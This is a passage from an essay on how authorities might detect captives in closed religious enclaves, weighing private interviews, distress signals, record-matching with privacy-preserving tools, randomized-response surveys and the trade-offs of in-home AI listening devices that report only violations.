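Suppose every member had to meet an official alone at 12, 15, 18, 21 and 30, and then every ten years until 70. If about 65 members reach each age every year, that comes to just under 600 meetings a year. Jonas, who is 29, would have his next meeting within a year. Meeting every adult for an hour each year would find people sooner but take roughly five times as many meetings. The authority could also choose each date at random within the year, so that elders have less time to coach anyone on what to say.

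Officials should visit anyone who does not come, whatever excuse the family offers. That way, they would find people like Jonas's aunt, who can't reach a telephone without her carers' help. If a carer refused to leave the room, a judge could order them to leave.

Members would find it easier to use an embassy if it also issued replacement passports, tested eyes and sold stamps, because they would have an innocent reason to go in.

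Distress signals can work among strangers. In 2020 the Canadian Women's Foundation publicised a hand signal for people who cannot speak openly: show a palm, tuck in the thumb and fold the fingers over it. The following year a missing 16-year-old girl used it from a car in Kentucky, and another driver recognised it and called the police. But captors can learn a public signal too, so a private one would be safer in an enclave. At 12, Ruth could choose a harmless phrase, such as a question about the official's dog. If she ever used it in a letter or on the phone, an official would visit her on a pretext. A father who knew about such phrases might force her to tell him hers, but she could give him a false one.

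People who have left can speak more freely than those inside, and they know whose card is in the safe. They may also be angry or remember things that have since changed, so officials should treat their accounts as a reason to investigate. A lack of departures can also be a warning sign. At the rate estimated earlier for Israel's ultra-Orthodox, an enclave with 3,000 adults would lose about 21 a year. If nobody left for three years, everyone there might be happy, but inspectors should probably visit that enclave first.

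Records can reveal problems even when members are afraid to report them. If a girl took a reading test at nine but misses the next one at thirteen, someone should visit her. Deaths are harder to interpret because small numbers vary so much. Suppose an enclave averages three deaths of young adults every two years. By chance alone, it would have four or more in a single year about once every fifteen years, and in a typical year two or three out of 40 such enclaves would have that many. Officials should therefore investigate the causes of those deaths before they suspect the elders.

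### Learning an answer without seeing the data

Matching records can itself invade privacy, since a clerk looking for one missing girl might read everyone's medical history. Andrew Trask and colleagues address this kind of problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which grew out of work around OpenMined, a privacy organisation, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Structured transparency means controlling exactly who can learn what from information, and for what purpose. An airport sniffer dog is a familiar example, because it can reveal that a suitcase contains explosives without anyone seeing the clothes inside.

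The framework has five parts. Input privacy lets people compute with data they cannot see. Output privacy stops them from inferring the data from the answer. Input verification checks that the data are genuine, and output verification checks that the calculation was correct. Flow governance determines who may change what the system reveals.

Engineers have built several tools of this kind. Employers in Boston have measured the pay gap between men and women across the city without showing anyone their payrolls. In 2025 Google released software that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. An authority could use similar methods to compare its register of births with the school's list of pupils and the clinic's list of patients. Officials might find that three children were on neither list, without learning anything about the others. The comparison would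 be useless, however, if the clinic had entered false names, as happened to the detainees from Kharkiv. Trask and colleagues present the tools as only part of a solution.

Some methods also protect people who make accusations. Callisto, an American non-profit, lets people record who sexually assaulted them and connects them with help if somebody else names the same attacker. In an enclave, this could bring together several women who each thought she was the only one. It would do little for a captive whose captor had no other victims.

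Survey researchers have another method, which dates from the 1960s. Each member is asked whether someone is keeping her from leaving, then tosses a coin where nobody can see it. If it lands heads, she answers yes whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. Nobody can hold a yes against her, because it may only mean heads. But suppose all 5,000 members take part and 50 are captive. Officials should expect about 2,525 yeses, compared with 2,500 if everyone were free, and chance often moves the total by 35 or more. The method could easily show that a third of the members wanted to leave, but it couldn't reliably detect 50 captives. It also wouldn't identify them, which somebody must do to free them.

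Cryptography also can't show that a person spoke freely. A digital signature can prove that someone used Jonas's key to sign a statement, and that nobody has changed the statement since. If an elder stood beside him holding his insulin while he signed, the signature would look the same. Some online voting systems address this problem by letting a voter give a bully a fake password that seems to work but casts a vote nobody counts. These systems assume that the voter received the real password in private. An enclave would still need a private room and an official whom members trusted. Software meant to detect fear in a voice would not replace them, since a girl who has never met an outsider may be afraid of the official.

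### AI monitors that report only violations

An AI device in each home could listen to everything, erase what it heard immediately, and send a message only if it heard something like a husband threatening to lock his wife in. No official would hear the family's quarrels or prayers, and the device could detect threats against people too frightened to complain.

Even a very accurate device would cause trouble. If the enclave has 1,000 homes and each device gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, innocent households will get about 36 visits a year. People who know that a device in the kitchen is listening will also watch what they say, even if it never reports them, while a careful captor will avoid detection by making his threats in the barn. Amish families would have to accept in their homes the kind of technology they have organized their lives to avoid.

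Silence is also hard to interpret. If a device sends a message only when it detects a violation, officials can't tell a peaceful house from one where somebody has put the device in a drawer. The device would have to report regularly that it was working, and officials would have to visit whenever those reports stopped.

The greatest danger is that whoever controls the device can change what counts as a violation. A microphone that can detect a threat to Jonas can also detect Judith criticising the elders. A government could add "disturbing the unity of the community" to the list of violations with one update, and if the elders controlled the updates, they could remove threats from the list.

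It would help if the authority published the list, required its own consent and the enclave's for any change, and let independent engineers test the device with recorded conversations. But members would still have to trust that the device in the kitchen was the same as the one the engineers tested. For these reasons, no authority should put such devices in everyone's home. Jonas's aunt might reasonably ask for one by her bed, as long as an official had asked her about it in private and she could have it removed later.

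Monitoring is much easier to justify when it applies to people who hold power over others. A system could check the constable's log of requests and alert a judge whenever he had not returned somebody's identity card within a day. It could do the same for gate closures, quarantine orders and detentions, without monitoring what a family says at supper. Elders could avoid these checks by giving orders aloud instead of writing them down. The authority would then again depend on Jonas telling someone in private.
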